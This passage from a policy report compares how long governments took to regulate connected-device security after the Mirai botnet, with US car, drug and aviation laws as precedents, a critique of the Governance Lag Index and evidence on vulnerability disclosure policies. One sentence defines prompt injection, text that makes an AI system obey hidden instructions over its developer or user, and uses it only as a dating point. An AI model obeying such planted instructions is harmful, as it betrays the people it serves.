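| EU, Cyber Resilience Act (reporting) | 10 Oct 2024 | 11 Sept 2026 | 153 / 176 | 139 / 162 | 96 / 119 |
| EU, Cyber Resilience Act (main duties) | 10 Oct 2024 | 11 Dec 2027 | 153 / 191 | 139 / 177 | 96 / 134 |
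| Median of the seven rules | | | 118 / 148 | 103 / 133 | 60 / 90 |

The median device rule applied about twelve years after mass deployment, eleven years after the first warning and seven and a half years after the first large harm. The Cyber Resilience Act is counted once, by the date its main duties apply.

For Japan and Singapore, "enacted" means the day the authority issued the rule. For the EU's radio rules, it means the day the Commission adopted the delegated act. Britain and Australia each passed an Act first and filled in the details by regulation, so the table uses the date of the Act. Using the date of Australia's detailed rules instead would add three months to its enactment figures and change no others.

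The gap between the fastest and slowest rules is about 96 months whichever starting date is used, because changing the date shifts every delay by the same amount. The ratio between them does change. The EU took three and a half times as long as California when measured from the 2016 Dyn attack, but only twice as long when measured from deployment.

Part of the gap comes from the time between enacting rules and applying them. Singapore allowed six months, Japan 13 and Australia 15, while the EU ended up allowing 45 for its radio rules. If the EU had given manufacturers Britain's 17 months to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, the main duties would have applied in March 2026, the same month as Australia's.

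### How far the choices matter

The deployment date could plausibly be two years earlier or later. The median delay from deployment is 172 months with the earliest date and 124 months with the latest, so it exceeds ten years for any plausible date. The order of the countries stays the same.

The choice of warning date changes the delay less. Starting from January 2012, when a hacker published the flaw in TRENDnet's cameras, adds about 14 months. The Carna census was announced on an English-language mailing list, so it may not be a fair starting point for every government, but Japan, at least, had its own evidence. A national research institute there watches more than 300,000 unused internet addresses, which should receive no ordinary traffic. *Comprehensive Package of IoT Security Measures in Japan* (Hashimoto, 2018) reports that these addresses received 12.9 billion packets (the small units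 in which data travels) in 2013, 25.7 billion in 2014 and 54.5 billion in 2015. These figures cover attacks of all kinds, so they are a less specific warning than the Carna census, but they roughly doubled each year from 2013 to 2015, before Mirai existed.

The harm date hardly moves unless the definition of large harm changes. Counting from the attack on OVH in September 2016 adds one month to the delay. Treating the TRENDnet exposure as the first large harm would raise the median from 90 months to about 148.

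The bigger question is which rules belong in the list. Singapore's rule covers a single type of product, while the Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly everything with software in it, so unsurprisingly Singapore's came first. California's law covers many devices but requires little of their makers. The median time from the Dyn attack to a rule's application is 90 months in the main table, and the next table shows how it changes with different lists of rules.

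| Change to the list | Median, months |
|---|---|
| Leave out Singapore, the narrowest in products | 98 |
| Leave out California, the lightest in duties | 98 |
| Leave out California, Japan and Singapore | 109 |
| Leave out the EU radio rules, which expire in 2027 | 72 |
| Add Oregon | 72 |
| Add the US federal government, still without a rule | 98 |
| Add six jurisdictions without a rule | more than 121 |

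The last row needs some explanation. The United States still has no general federal rule 121 months after the Dyn attack, so its delay is censored at that figure. Strictly speaking, the delay for the EU's main duties is also censored, because they don't apply until December 2027 and that date could still move. The other six of the seven rules already apply. Across those six, the EU's main duties and six jurisdictions that have no rule, the median delay of the thirteen is more than 121 months.

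Six such jurisdictions would be easy to find, but it is harder to decide which to count. A small country that buys its cameras from the same factories as its neighbours may see little point in legislating, and if every member of the United Nations were included, the median would mostly reflect countries that never considered the question. A fair list would contain places with a large market for devices and a working regulator. Still, 90 months is the delay for governments that did act, and the delay for governments in general is longer.

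Including the Oregon row lowers the median by a year and a half, even though Oregon's law is nearly a copy of California's and adds almost no new information.

### Laws that copy one another

Several of the other rules are also related. According to the Australian factsheet, the country's standards closely follow the first three principles of the European standard EN 303 645 and Britain's 2023 regulations. IMDA cited Japan's requirements when it published Singapore's, and noted that Britain had begun to evaluate similar ones. The EU's legislators noted in the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act that several other countries had already acted.

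METI's *☆1 Security Requirement and Conformance Criteria*, a table by Japan's economy ministry, shows how similar the rules are. For the requirement that passwords be unique to each device or set by the user, it lists the matching clauses in the European standard, the British regulations, American federal guidance, Singapore's labelling scheme and Japan's own 2019 ordinance. Officials in these countries were reading one another's drafts, though similar wording does not prove copying, because a ban on shared passwords is the obvious answer to Mirai.

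When a country copies another's rules, its delay from the Dyn attack mainly measures how long it waited before deciding to copy. The gap between the two countries' rules is a better measure of how fast a government can act once another has done the drafting. Australia's rules applied 22 months after Britain's, and Singapore's applied 12 months after Japan's, which suggests that later adopters can move quickly when they choose to.

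The two EU rows are even more closely related, and it makes sense to treat them as stages of one policy. When the Commission repealed the radio rules, it explained that the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements include all the elements of the older ones (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339*, 2026). Products sold between August 2025 and December 2027 remain subject to inspection under the old rules, but after that there is a single regime.

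If related rules are counted together, there were perhaps four separate efforts, in California, Japan, Britain and the EU. Their first binding rules applied 38, 41, 90 and 105 months after the Dyn attack, a median of 66. California and Japan probably worked in parallel. A Japanese advisory council had studied the problem from 2017 and reported on 12 September 2018, sixteen days before Governor Brown signed SB 327, and the two texts offer manufacturers almost the same choice of password methods.

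The four governments faced the same products from the same manufacturers, with the same botnet in the news, so connected devices count as one case of how long legislators take to deal with a new technology. The differences between the four show how widely governments can vary on a single case. A forecaster needs more cases, and they have to come from other technologies.

### Cars, medicines and aeroplanes

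Three well-documented older examples come from the United States, where Congress passed a general law on the safe design of cars in 1966, laws on the safety and effectiveness of medicines in 1938 and 1962, and a law on civil aircraft in 1926. Older statutes often took effect in stages, so the delays compared here end at enactment. For connected devices, the median delay to enactment was 118 months from deployment, 103 from the first warning and 60 from the first large harm.

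| Law | Years from mass use | Years from first warning | Years from first large harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected devices (median of seven rules) | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Cars, 1966 | 53 | 29 | 36 |
| Medicines, safety, 1938 | about 58 | 33 | under 1 |
| Medicines, effectiveness, 1962 | 5 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Aircraft, 1926 | law came first | 18 | no clear event |

Cars are by far the slowest case. More than a million motor vehicles were on American roads in 1913, and by 1930 they were killing over 30,000 people a year. States had set speed limits since the start of the century and later licensed drivers, but the federal government did not regulate how cars were built. The usual view was that drivers and roads caused accidents, so evidence about car design came only after many people had died. In 1937 the Detroit surgeon Claire Straith described facial injuries from car crashes in the *Journal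 of the American Medical Association* and urged manufacturers to pad their dashboards. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966, and most of the first standards for new cars applied from 1 January 1968.

This delay is much shorter if it is counted from a different starting point. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused manufacturers of neglecting safety, came out in November 1965, and Congress acted within ten months.

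Medicines show the same split. Packaged remedies were on sale across the country by about 1880, and in 1905 the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams documented deaths caused by some of them in a series for *Collier's* magazine. Congress responded in 1906 with a law against adulterated and mislabelled drugs, but it did not require companies to test medicines before selling them. In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide, dissolved in a poisonous solvent it had not tested. More than a hundred people died, many of them children. Inspectors could pursue the company only for calling the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. On 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths, President Roosevelt signed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

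That speed is misleading because Congress had been considering a reform bill since 1933, and the deaths helped to get reform passed. The same happened with thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany on 1 October 1957. In November 1961 a German paediatrician linked it to severe birth defects, and the manufacturer withdrew it there within days. President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments eleven months later, on 10 October 1962. But Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mostly about prices, and the law's best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, had little to do with thalidomide's harm. An American official had already used the 1938 law to keep the drug off the US market. The delay in requiring proof of effectiveness was 24 years, counted from 1938, when Congress settled for evidence of safety alone.

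Aviation is the one case in which the law came before mass use. The first death of an aeroplane passenger was on 17 September 1908, and the first scheduled airline service began in Florida on 1 January 1914. The Air Commerce Act became law on 20 May 1926, about 18 years after that death and 12 years after the first airline service. The first federal rules on licensing aircraft and pilots took effect at the end of that year. American airlines carried only about 6,000 passengers in 1926, and millions of people flew only later, when the rules were already in place.

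Regulation took less time to reach connected devices than cars on every measure, but more time than it took to reach medicines when measured from the first large harm. The ten-year delay from deployment for devices is neither unusually long nor unusually short among these technologies. But "typical" means little here, because one law came before mass use and another came more than half a century after it.

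These are landmark laws that people remember partly because they followed disasters, so they make short delays between harm and law look more common than they are. The examples are also all American, and Britain was regulating civil flying by 1919, seven years before Congress did.

Regulation generally came faster where a government could extend a system it already had. In 1938 and 1962 Congress strengthened a law that the Food and Drug Administration already enforced, whereas in 1966 it had to create a new federal regulator of car design. Japan and Singapore likewise added device security to approval systems they already ran. But an existing system doesn't guarantee speed. The EU also built its radio rules on an existing law, and it took 105 months to apply them.

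### The Governance Lag Index

One recent project tries to turn comparisons like these into a single number for AI. Failure-First, a small research effort on the safety of AI in robots and other machines, publishes a Governance Lag Index. Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, a working paper, defines it with four dates: the first documentation of a failure, the first non-binding framework that addresses it, the enactment of a law, and the point at which an authority can enforce it. The index adds up the three intervals between them:

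(framework − documentation) + (enactment − framework) + (enforcement − enactment)

The two middle dates cancel, which leaves the enforcement date minus the documentation date. The index is therefore the delay from first warning to application. The four-part formula adds nothing to that total, though the separate intervals can show which stages took longest. The delay is sensible to measure, but there are problems with the data.

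Wedd's comparison with other industries gives delays of about 4.5 months for aviation, 4 months for nuclear power, 7 years for medicines and 82 months for finance, against more than 40 months and counting for AI. The AI figure starts in September 2022, when researchers first documented prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text so that an AI system obeys them instead of its developer or user. Most of the other figures start with a disaster. The aviation figure runs from the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018 to the worldwide grounding in March 2019, and the finance figure from the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 to a rule on bank trading in 2015. Counting from the first warning for AI but from the first large harm for most of the others makes AI look slower.

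The end points differ as well. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX with powers they had held for decades, so 4.5 months is the response time of an established regulator and has little bearing on how long a new law takes. For aviation and nuclear power, Wedd's table also dates the documentation to official reports that came out after the enforcement, so the formula would give a negative delay.

In a larger version of the dataset, with 90 events, Failure-First reports a median delay of 2,032 days, or about five and a half years, and a range of 65 to 3,008 days. The median covers only the nine events that have reached enforcement. The other 81 have not, and without their ages it is unclear how much leaving them out shortens the median. The shortest delay ended in a recall of Waymo's self-driving cars by the American road safety regulator, again under existing powers. The longest began in 2016 with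 evidence of racial bias in COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It ended in 2024, with no law named.

Failure-First then compares its AI median of about 67 months with "typical" times of 12 to 36 months in aviation and 36 to 84 in pharmaceuticals. Those are roughly how long an established regulator takes to approve a new aircraft or a new class of drug. The product stays off the market during that wait, whereas an AI product stays on sale during the wait for a law.

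The project's figures do not always agree. For prompt injection, the 90-event version gives 136 days from documentation to the first framework. An earlier Failure-First brief, based on ten events, gives about 1,421 days for the same step. That would put the first framework in the summer of 2026, months after the brief appeared. The brief warns that ten events are too few for statistical conclusions, and Wedd calls the index a proposal that still needs validation. The project also sells services based on its research, which gives it an interest in reporting long delays, though that is no reason to dismiss the work.

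By the index's definition, the delay for connected devices was 81 months in California and 133 in Britain, counted from the Carna announcement to the day the duties applied. Both are longer than the 67-month median for AI. That median leaves out every AI failure still waiting for a rule, so it cannot show that AI is being regulated faster than devices were. But it also does not support Wedd's claim that AI's delay significantly exceeds the precedents, once those include a slow one such as device security.

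## What set the device laws in motion?

Lawyers and journalists often trace the device laws to Mirai, the botnet that disrupted Dyn in October 2016. Law360's *Calif. Legislature Takes Aim At IoT Security* (2017) opened its account of SB 327 with the attack, though it dated it to September. *California Becomes First State to Regulate IOT Devices*, a note on the signed law from the law firm Troutman, also mentioned the attack. This explanation is plausible because politicians and officials in Washington, Sacramento and London all took up device security within ten months of the attack. But scandals about talking toys broke in the same months, and some governments had already started work on device security.

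### Focusing events

Political scientists call an incident that pushes a problem onto the agenda a focusing event. The term comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy*, which divides policymaking into three streams: the problems competing for attention, the proposals specialists work out, and politics, which includes who holds office, what interest groups want and how politicians read the public mood. A law becomes likely when the three meet, and such opportunities tend to be short. A disaster can supply the problem, but somebody must already have a workable proposal, and enough legislators must want it.

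Kingdon's definition of a focusing event was loose, so Thomas Birkland narrowed it enough for researchers to test. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, including Birkland, 2021) restates his version. A potential focusing event is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or a sign of harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. The event is called "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether it will have any effect.

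Disasters and accidents put issues on the agenda more often than they lead to laws. Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* and found that most changed which issues dominated debate. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill also broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings regularly take over the agenda and seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues think single events rarely open an opportunity for change, which usually takes an accumulation of experience.

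The Dyn attack meets most of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden, it was the largest attack of its kind at the time, and members of Congress learned of it at the same time as the public. But the harm was spread over millions of people who could not reach Twitter for a few hours, so they had little reason to organise. The owners of the hijacked cameras had lost nothing.

### What followed the Dyn attack

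Congress reacted first. On 16 November 2016, 26 days after the attack, two House subcommittees held a joint hearing that five Democrats had requested. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's transcript, *Understanding the Role of Connected Devices in Recent Cyberattacks* (2017), records general agreement about the problem. Kevin Fu, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, testified that selling an insecure product cost a manufacturer almost nothing and that no national laboratory tested devices before sale. Dale Drew, the security chief of the network company Level 3, wanted to try industry standards, and pressure on manufacturers to follow them, before regulation.

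Schneier went further and asked for minimum standards that set the result and leave the method to the manufacturer. He also wanted a new federal agency, because a single phone that monitored his health and controlled his thermostat already fell under several regulators. Greg Walden, the Republican who chaired the hearing, did not rule out regulation but objected that the United States could not regulate the world. Schneier replied that companies write software once and sell it everywhere, so a rule in one large market would improve products elsewhere, much as California's limits on car emissions had affected the rest of the country.

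The proposals did not have majority support. Eight days earlier, voters had kept Republicans in control of both houses and given them the presidency. Walden joked that Congress would delete two agencies for every one it created. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, had a bill under which NIST would write security standards, but it had not advanced. She told Schneier that with new agencies and new regulations "we are dead in the water".

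Schneier answered that fear would change their minds. He said that a small-government administration had produced a new federal agency 44 days after the attacks of September 2001, which killed nearly three thousand people. President Bush opened a White House office for homeland security within weeks, but Congress did not create the Department of Homeland Security until November 2002, 14 months after the attacks and later than Schneier remembered.

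The Senate bill of August 2017 could survive in that Congress because it needed no new agency and dealt only with the government's own devices. Its link to Mirai is fairly direct, since one of its sponsors, Mark Warner, had written to federal agencies about insecure devices within a week of the Dyn attack. The final version left the standards to NIST, as Eshoo had wanted.

Documents suggest that Britain's push for device laws began before the Mirai attack on Dyn, although officials started their review two or three months after it. The target of making most new online products secure by default by 2021 came from a national strategy that ministers published on 1 November 2016. That was only eleven days after the attack, so officials had almost certainly written most of the strategy beforehand. The *Secure by Design* report of March 2018 gave two reasons for acting: weak devices put their owners'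 privacy and safety at risk, and attackers could use large numbers of them against the wider economy. Mirai illustrates the second reason but has little to do with the first.

The European Commission had also signalled a certification scheme for connected devices in 2016, according to *Regulating IoT*, a summer 2017 article by Brass, Tanczer and colleagues. The press reported the plan in early October, after Mirai's attacks on OVH and Krebs but more than two weeks before the attack on Dyn. The plan led in 2019 to a certification framework that is voluntary for manufacturers.

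### Toys and the order of dates

Several other events could have prompted the same laws, and the dates rule some of them out.

| Date | Possible trigger | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Breach at the toy maker VTech exposes families' data | |
| Early October 2016 | | Press reports the Commission's certification plan |
| 21 October 2016 | Dyn attack | |
| 16 November 2016 | | House hearing |
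| 6 December 2016 | Complaint to the FTC about the Cayla doll | |
| December 2016 or January 2017 | | British review begins |
| 13 February 2017 | | SB 327 introduced as a placeholder |
| 17 February 2017 | Germany bans Cayla | |
| Late February 2017 | Leak of recordings from CloudPets soft toys | |
| 20 March 2017 | | SB 327 becomes a device bill |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry ransomware | |
| August 2017 | | US Senate bill |
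| 2 December 2020 | | EU governments call for device rules |
| 13 December 2020 | News of the SolarWinds attack | |
| 2 July 2021 | Kaseya attack | |
| September 2021 | | Commission announces the Cyber Resilience Act |

Whether the toys could have prompted SB 327 depends on which of two dates counts as its start. Jackson filed the bill on 13 February, before the German ban and the CloudPets leak, so neither can explain why she filed it. But that bill was empty. The device rules came on 20 March, 150 days after the Dyn attack and 31 days after the German ban, and late enough for the CloudPets leak to have influenced them too. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, treated the March text as the start, writing in April that Jackson had introduced the bill "last month".

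The bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, first argued for it as a way to protect children. Three days after the device text appeared, the group's *The Dangers of Talking Teddy Bears and Toasters* (2017) warned of strangers watching babies sleep or talking to children through a toy, and did not mention botnets. By 16 April, its *No excuses* (2017) mentioned hijacked webcams that had taken down major sites, but only after citing VTech and CloudPets. At the committee hearing in May, Jackson held up a Cayla doll and told colleagues that connected products were "blowing our privacy rights to smithereens", Government Technology reported.

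The Center for Democracy & Technology, another supporter, gave Mirai more weight. Its letter of 2 May 2017 listed the botnet first, then ransomware on hotel locks and thermostats, and then the toys. The thermostat example was weak, because Schneier had described it as a researchers' demonstration. Consumer Reports (2018), supporting the slimmed-down bill the following February, concentrated on Cayla and on children's smartwatches that let a stranger track and talk to the wearer.

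The legislature's official reasons were closer to the toy campaign's. Reed Smith's *California legislature seeks to regulate IoT data security* (2018) quotes the Senate's floor analysis, a summary that staff prepare for senators before a vote. The analysis described devices that collect an "immense amount of private information" and strangers who might spy on homes or speak through the devices. The law firm adds that legislators cited hackable dolls and cars.

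Public reasons are imperfect evidence of motives, since a senator who wants votes may well talk about a doll instead of a video recorder, whatever first worried her. But the March text is consistent with the speeches. Most of its duties concerned what a device recorded and whether its owner knew, and it had no rule on passwords.

California had also regulated voice recognition in televisions before Mirai existed. The Assembly's privacy committee introduced the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1116* (2015) in February 2015, and it became law that year. It requires companies to tell people about a connected television's voice recognition during setup. The definition of a connected television, which appears in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1395* (2019), excludes set-top boxes and digital video recorders, which were among the products that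 Carna and Mirai took over. Legislators in 2015 were worried about eavesdropping, a risk that video recorders did not pose.

Mirai's influence on California's law appears later, in the password clause that the Assembly added in August 2018. That clause would have done nothing about Cayla, because a stranger nearby could connect to the doll over Bluetooth. The Assembly covered such toys separately by adding Bluetooth devices to the law. The enacted law addresses both scandals, although the toys did more to start it.

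### Germany's ten-week ban

Germany used an existing law against the Cayla doll. Its telecommunications statute prohibited transmitters disguised as everyday objects and suited to secret listening, a rule aimed at spying equipment. Consumer groups in several countries publicised the doll's flaws on 6 December 2016. On 17 February 2017, 73 days later, Germany's telecoms regulator, the Federal Network Agency, declared Cayla an illegal listening device and ordered it off the market. That November the agency used the same rule against children's smartwatches with a listening function.

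The ban applied to owners as well as shops, because the statute made it illegal even to possess such a device, and the agency told parents to put the dolls out of use. In this respect the old German rule went further than any of the newer device laws discussed so far, which largely leave products already in people's homes alone.

The United States was slower to act on the same doll. The Public News Service reported that the doll was still on sale there on the eve of the California hearing, and California's duties took effect more than 34 months after the German ban.

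But Germany was fast because Cayla happened to fit a prohibition written for another purpose. A webcam doesn't hide its microphone, so the agency could not have used the rule against the cameras in the Mirai botnet. German buyers had no general security rule for wireless devices until August 2025.

### Ransomware, supply-chain attacks and the EU

WannaCry spread on 12 May 2017, locking files on about 200,000 computers in some 150 countries and demanding payment. It came too late to have started SB 327 or the British review. It also attacked Windows computers, which fall outside this report's definition of connected devices and which Britain later left out of its law.

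The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is different because it covers nearly every kind of software. In making its case for the Act, the Commission cited WannaCry and the Kaseya attack of July 2021. In the Kaseya attack, criminals used the company's network management software to reach its customers, forcing a Swedish supermarket chain to close hundreds of shops. This is called a supply-chain attack because the attackers get in through the victim's supplier. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, another supply-chain attack, intruders hid malicious code in an update that thousands of organisations installed.

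EU governments asked for security requirements for connected devices on 2 December 2020, eleven days before the news about SolarWinds broke and seven months before Kaseya, so neither supply-chain attack can explain the request. By September 2022 the Commission was proposing a law on almost all hardware and software. The attacks in between probably helped to widen the law, though officials also had a practical reason to include software, since most devices depend on it.

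If so, these attacks lengthened the delay, since the Act's breadth is one reason for its three-year transition.

The toys influenced the EU's wireless rules more than Mirai did. The delegated act of October 2021 applies its privacy duties to internet-connected equipment, and also to toys, childcare equipment and wearable devices even if they cannot connect to the internet. It therefore covers a Bluetooth doll, which a law responding only to Mirai would have had little reason to include.

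### Why so little happened before 2016

The warnings of 2012 and 2013 had reached regulators, but official policy on both sides of the Atlantic was to leave manufacturers alone. According to a staff memo for the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hearing entitled "Understanding the Role of Connected Devices in Recent Cyber Attacks"* (2016), FTC staff reported on connected devices in January 2015. They judged legislation specific to the Internet of Things premature and recommended self-regulation, though they did ask Congress for a general data security law. The House's 2015 hearing on the subject was titled "Exploring the Next Technology Frontier".

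Britain took a similar view. Brass and colleagues quote a 2014 report in which the Government Office for Science called for "a flexible and proportionate model for regulation", and they read this as a worry that strict rules would hold back growth. They found that the security principles then used in the EU and the United States were not binding, and correctly guessed that Europe might soon adopt stricter rules.

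Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes a theory that fits this period. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that a policy can stay unchanged for years when a stable arrangement controls both how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. They called this arrangement a policy monopoly. Before 2016, officials mostly defined connected devices as an industry to encourage, so manufacturers were the natural people to consult. After Mirai, critics could define the devices as a hazard to bystanders, but the old definition survived. At the 2016 hearing, Michael Burgess, the Republican chairman of the commerce subcommittee, still said that industry must take the lead.

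American policy then moved further from regulation. Buntz (2017) reported in *IoT Regulation* that Maureen Ohlhausen, the acting head of the FTC, preferred to wait until harm appeared or was likely before writing rules, and that President Trump had ordered agencies to remove two regulations for each new one. This was six months after the Dyn attack, so Ohlhausen evidently did not consider a day of website outages sufficient harm. Schneier offered an explanation at a conference that year, saying that a toy's maker faces consequences if the toy explodes, but nobody cares if it joins a botnet.

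Federal inaction gave California one more reason to legislate. Jim Steyer, the chief executive of Common Sense Media, told the Public News Service that nothing was moving nationally and that the state was leading the way. When the California bill went to the inactive file in June 2017, Common Sense Media's *Common Sense Kids Action Blasts Greedy Tech Industry* (2017) blamed industry lobbyists for spreading misleading information. The group was not neutral, but the provisions dropped by the time the bill came back were ones that business groups had attacked.

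### How much each trigger explains

| Trigger | Getting on the agenda | Content of the rules | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai, 2016 | Strong in the US Congress and Japan, partial in Britain, secondary in California | Bans on shared passwords | Little |
| Insecure toys, 2015 to 2017 | Strong in California | Bluetooth cover in California, toys named in the EU's wireless rules | Fast only in Germany, under an old law |
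| WannaCry, 2017 | Too late for California and Britain | Probably some of the EU Act's breadth | No clear effect |
| Supply-chain attacks, 2020 and 2021 | Too late for the EU governments' request | Probably much of the EU Act's breadth | Probably slowed the EU Act |

These ratings are judgements. Japan's is based on the ministry's own account of why it acted. Britain's is the hardest to decide, because the review could have started without Mirai, though it would probably have given less attention to passwords.

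The Mirai attack preceded all of these laws, so it cannot explain why some took longer than others. The first binding rules applied 38 months after the attack in California and 105 months after it in the EU. Japan and Britain responded to the problem at about the same time, but Japan's rules applied four years earlier, largely because Japan could amend an existing standard while Britain needed a new Act.

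The laws also came later than the theory of focusing events predicts. DeLeo and colleagues place policy change in the short period when the press and public are still paying attention. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill. California, the fastest of the device legislatures, took 23 months after Dyn to enact its law, and Britain took more than six years. By then, probably few people outside the field were still thinking about Dyn, and officials were continuing work that the attack had at most helped to start. In April 2017, Craig Spiezle, who ran the Online Trust Alliance, an industry group, had told Buntz that the country did not have seven years to regulate devices. He was thinking of the seven years between the Tylenol poisonings that killed seven people around Chicago in 1982 and the final packaging rule for all over-the-counter medicines in 1989.

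None of the device rules followed a fatal disaster, though Schneier had expected one to force a hasty law. The pressure came from smaller incidents, such as a leak of children's recordings or a day-long Twitter outage, and none was bad enough to make legislators hurry.

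## Did the rules change the devices?

The delays measured so far all end on the day a rule's duties begin. The start of those duties doesn't change the devices already in people's homes, and those in shops improve only if manufacturers comply. Nobody seems to have tested the same kinds of device before and after any of the laws, so the evidence is indirect. The longest series counts something anyone can check on a manufacturer's website.

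### Eight years of counting disclosure policies

Since 2018 the security company Copper Horse has recorded which makers of popular connected devices have a vulnerability disclosure policy, a published way for outsiders to report a security flaw. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's eighth count, produced for the industry body the IoT Security Foundation (IoTSF). The researchers add new makers from the best-seller listings of online shops around the world and drop those that have closed or left the market. They then search each maker's website for a policy.

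A policy either exists or doesn't, so the method does not rely on manufacturers' claims about themselves. But it does not directly measure passwords or flaws, and it gives a firm that sells a few pet feeders the same weight as Samsung. The researchers call a missing policy an "insecurity canary", a warning sign that the rest of the company's security may be poor.

| Year | Makers with a policy | Makers counted | Change in percentage points |
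|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | original list | |
| 2019 | 13.3% | original list | +3.6 |
| 2020 | 18.9% | original list | +5.6 |
| 2021 | 21.6% | original list | +2.7 |
| 2022 | 27.1% | 332 | +5.5 |
| 2023 | 24.0% | 446 | −3.1 |
| 2024 | 35.6% | 458 | +11.6 |
| 2025 | 40.5% | 491 | +4.9 |

The fall in 2023 occurred because the researchers added more than a hundred makers to the list that year, and the newcomers were less likely to have a policy. The 2024 count in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Neve and Rogers, 2024) shows the largest rise of the series. The British duties took effect between those two counts, but the timing alone does not show that they caused the whole rise.

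The longer trend does not support that. The share rose by an average of 4.4 points a year from 2018 to 2022 and by 4.5 points a year from 2022 to 2025. In 2022 the researchers projected from the existing trend that the share would be slightly under 40% in 2025, which is almost exactly what they found. On the enlarged list alone, though, the share rose by 8.3 points a year between 2023 and 2025, nearly twice the earlier rate. The two calculations differ because nobody knows how fast the makers added in 2023 had been improving before that.

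The years before 2024 are also a poor guide to how manufacturers would behave without regulation. British ministers published their draft code in March 2018 and decided to legislate in January 2020, so some manufacturers were probably preparing for the law long before it applied.

The content of the policies is better evidence that the law mattered. British rules require manufacturers to tell people who report a flaw when they will hear back, and the researchers have checked policies for this since 2020. The number of makers whose policy gave a timescale rose from 42 in 2023 to 97 in 2024 and 136 in 2025, while the number whose policy gave none stayed at about 65. All the net growth was therefore in policies with a timescale, some of which mention the PSTI Act by name.

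### What was on the shelves

Panesar and colleagues also looked at the makers of the most popular connected products in particular shops, a sample closer to what people buy than a worldwide list of firms.

| Shops | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 23 of 41 (56%) | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
| EU | 38 of 67 (57%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| US | 22 of 58 (38%) | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

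British and EU shops were level in 2023. A year later the British figure had risen by 17 points and the EU figure by 5. Shops in both places sell many of the same brands, so a worldwide improvement would have shown up in both. This is the clearest sign in the data that the British law changed something, and it fits with the law giving shops duties too.

In 2025 the other two narrowed the gap but were still about nine points behind. The American rise of 32 points is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers limited each shop to 15 makers that year. Walmart's sample fell from 29 makers to 15, which probably removed some of the more obscure ones. All these samples are small, and a popular brand may appear in several shops, so a few companies can change a figure substantially.

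The remaining gap in Britain is mostly at Amazon and Tesco. In 2025, all 15 makers at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a policy, but only 9 of 15 did at Amazon's British site, and Tesco had fallen from 9 of 10 to 11 of 15. Across the six British shops, 11 of the 81 entries were for makers with no policy. Unless their products fall outside the Act, those makers were breaking a duty that had applied for more than a year.

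Cheap products without a recognisable maker are a harder problem. On Walmart's site the researchers found a vehicle GPS tracker with no brand and a connected product from a brand that sells trousers. Nobody can report a flaw to a company they cannot identify, and a regulator would also have trouble identifying it.

### A policy on paper

Having a policy doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the reports. Panesar and colleagues found that the link printed in manuals for Tefal, the cookware and appliance brand, no longer worked. HackerOne, which handles flaw reports for manufacturers, publishes how often each client responds within its recommended times. The figure was 11% for the exercise-bike maker Peloton and 33% for the barbecue maker Weber. These numbers don't measure how serious the reports were, and a hardware flaw can take a long time to investigate.

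Weber was one of the makers that seem to have adopted a policy because of the law. Many of the new policies are in the legal section of a website, where a security researcher is unlikely to look first, and some can be found only through a search engine.

Of the 48 makers selling to businesses that Copper Horse tracks, 44 had a policy, even though the British duties do not cover business equipment. Professional buyers probably ask about security, which most householders don't. The 48 are a selection of companies and may not represent the whole business market.

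### The projection to 2040

Panesar and colleagues estimate that every maker will have a policy in about 2040 if the past trend continues. A year earlier, the projection was 2045. Of all makers, 59.5% still have no policy, and the share that do is rising by about four percentage points a year, so reaching all of them would take about fifteen years.

The projection leaves out the effect of laws that have yet to apply, chiefly the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The trend does include two counts made after the British duties began, so it is not quite a forecast of a world without regulation. A straight line to 100% is also unrealistic, because new companies keep arriving and fewer of them have a policy. Only 16 of the 68 makers added in 2025 (24%) had one, compared with 43% of those already on the list. If that continues, the share will level off below 100%.

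The researchers expect the EU's Act to speed things up in 2026, which is probably a year too early. Only the duty to report exploited flaws to the authorities began in September 2026. The duty to have a disclosure policy takes effect with the main requirements in December 2027.

### What manufacturers told the government

The UK government commissioned its own survey just before the rules took effect. DSIT's list of 394 manufacturers that sold connected products in Britain drew partly on Copper Horse's data. The department hoped for up to 150 interviews, but between 10 January and 20 March 2024 its contractors obtained 33 responses, 32 by telephone and one online.

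| Duty | Already met for all products | Thought they were likely to comply by 29 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact point for reports of flaws | 19 of 33 | 85% |
| Passwords | 17 of 33 | 85% |
| Stating how long updates will last | 9 of 33 | 88% |

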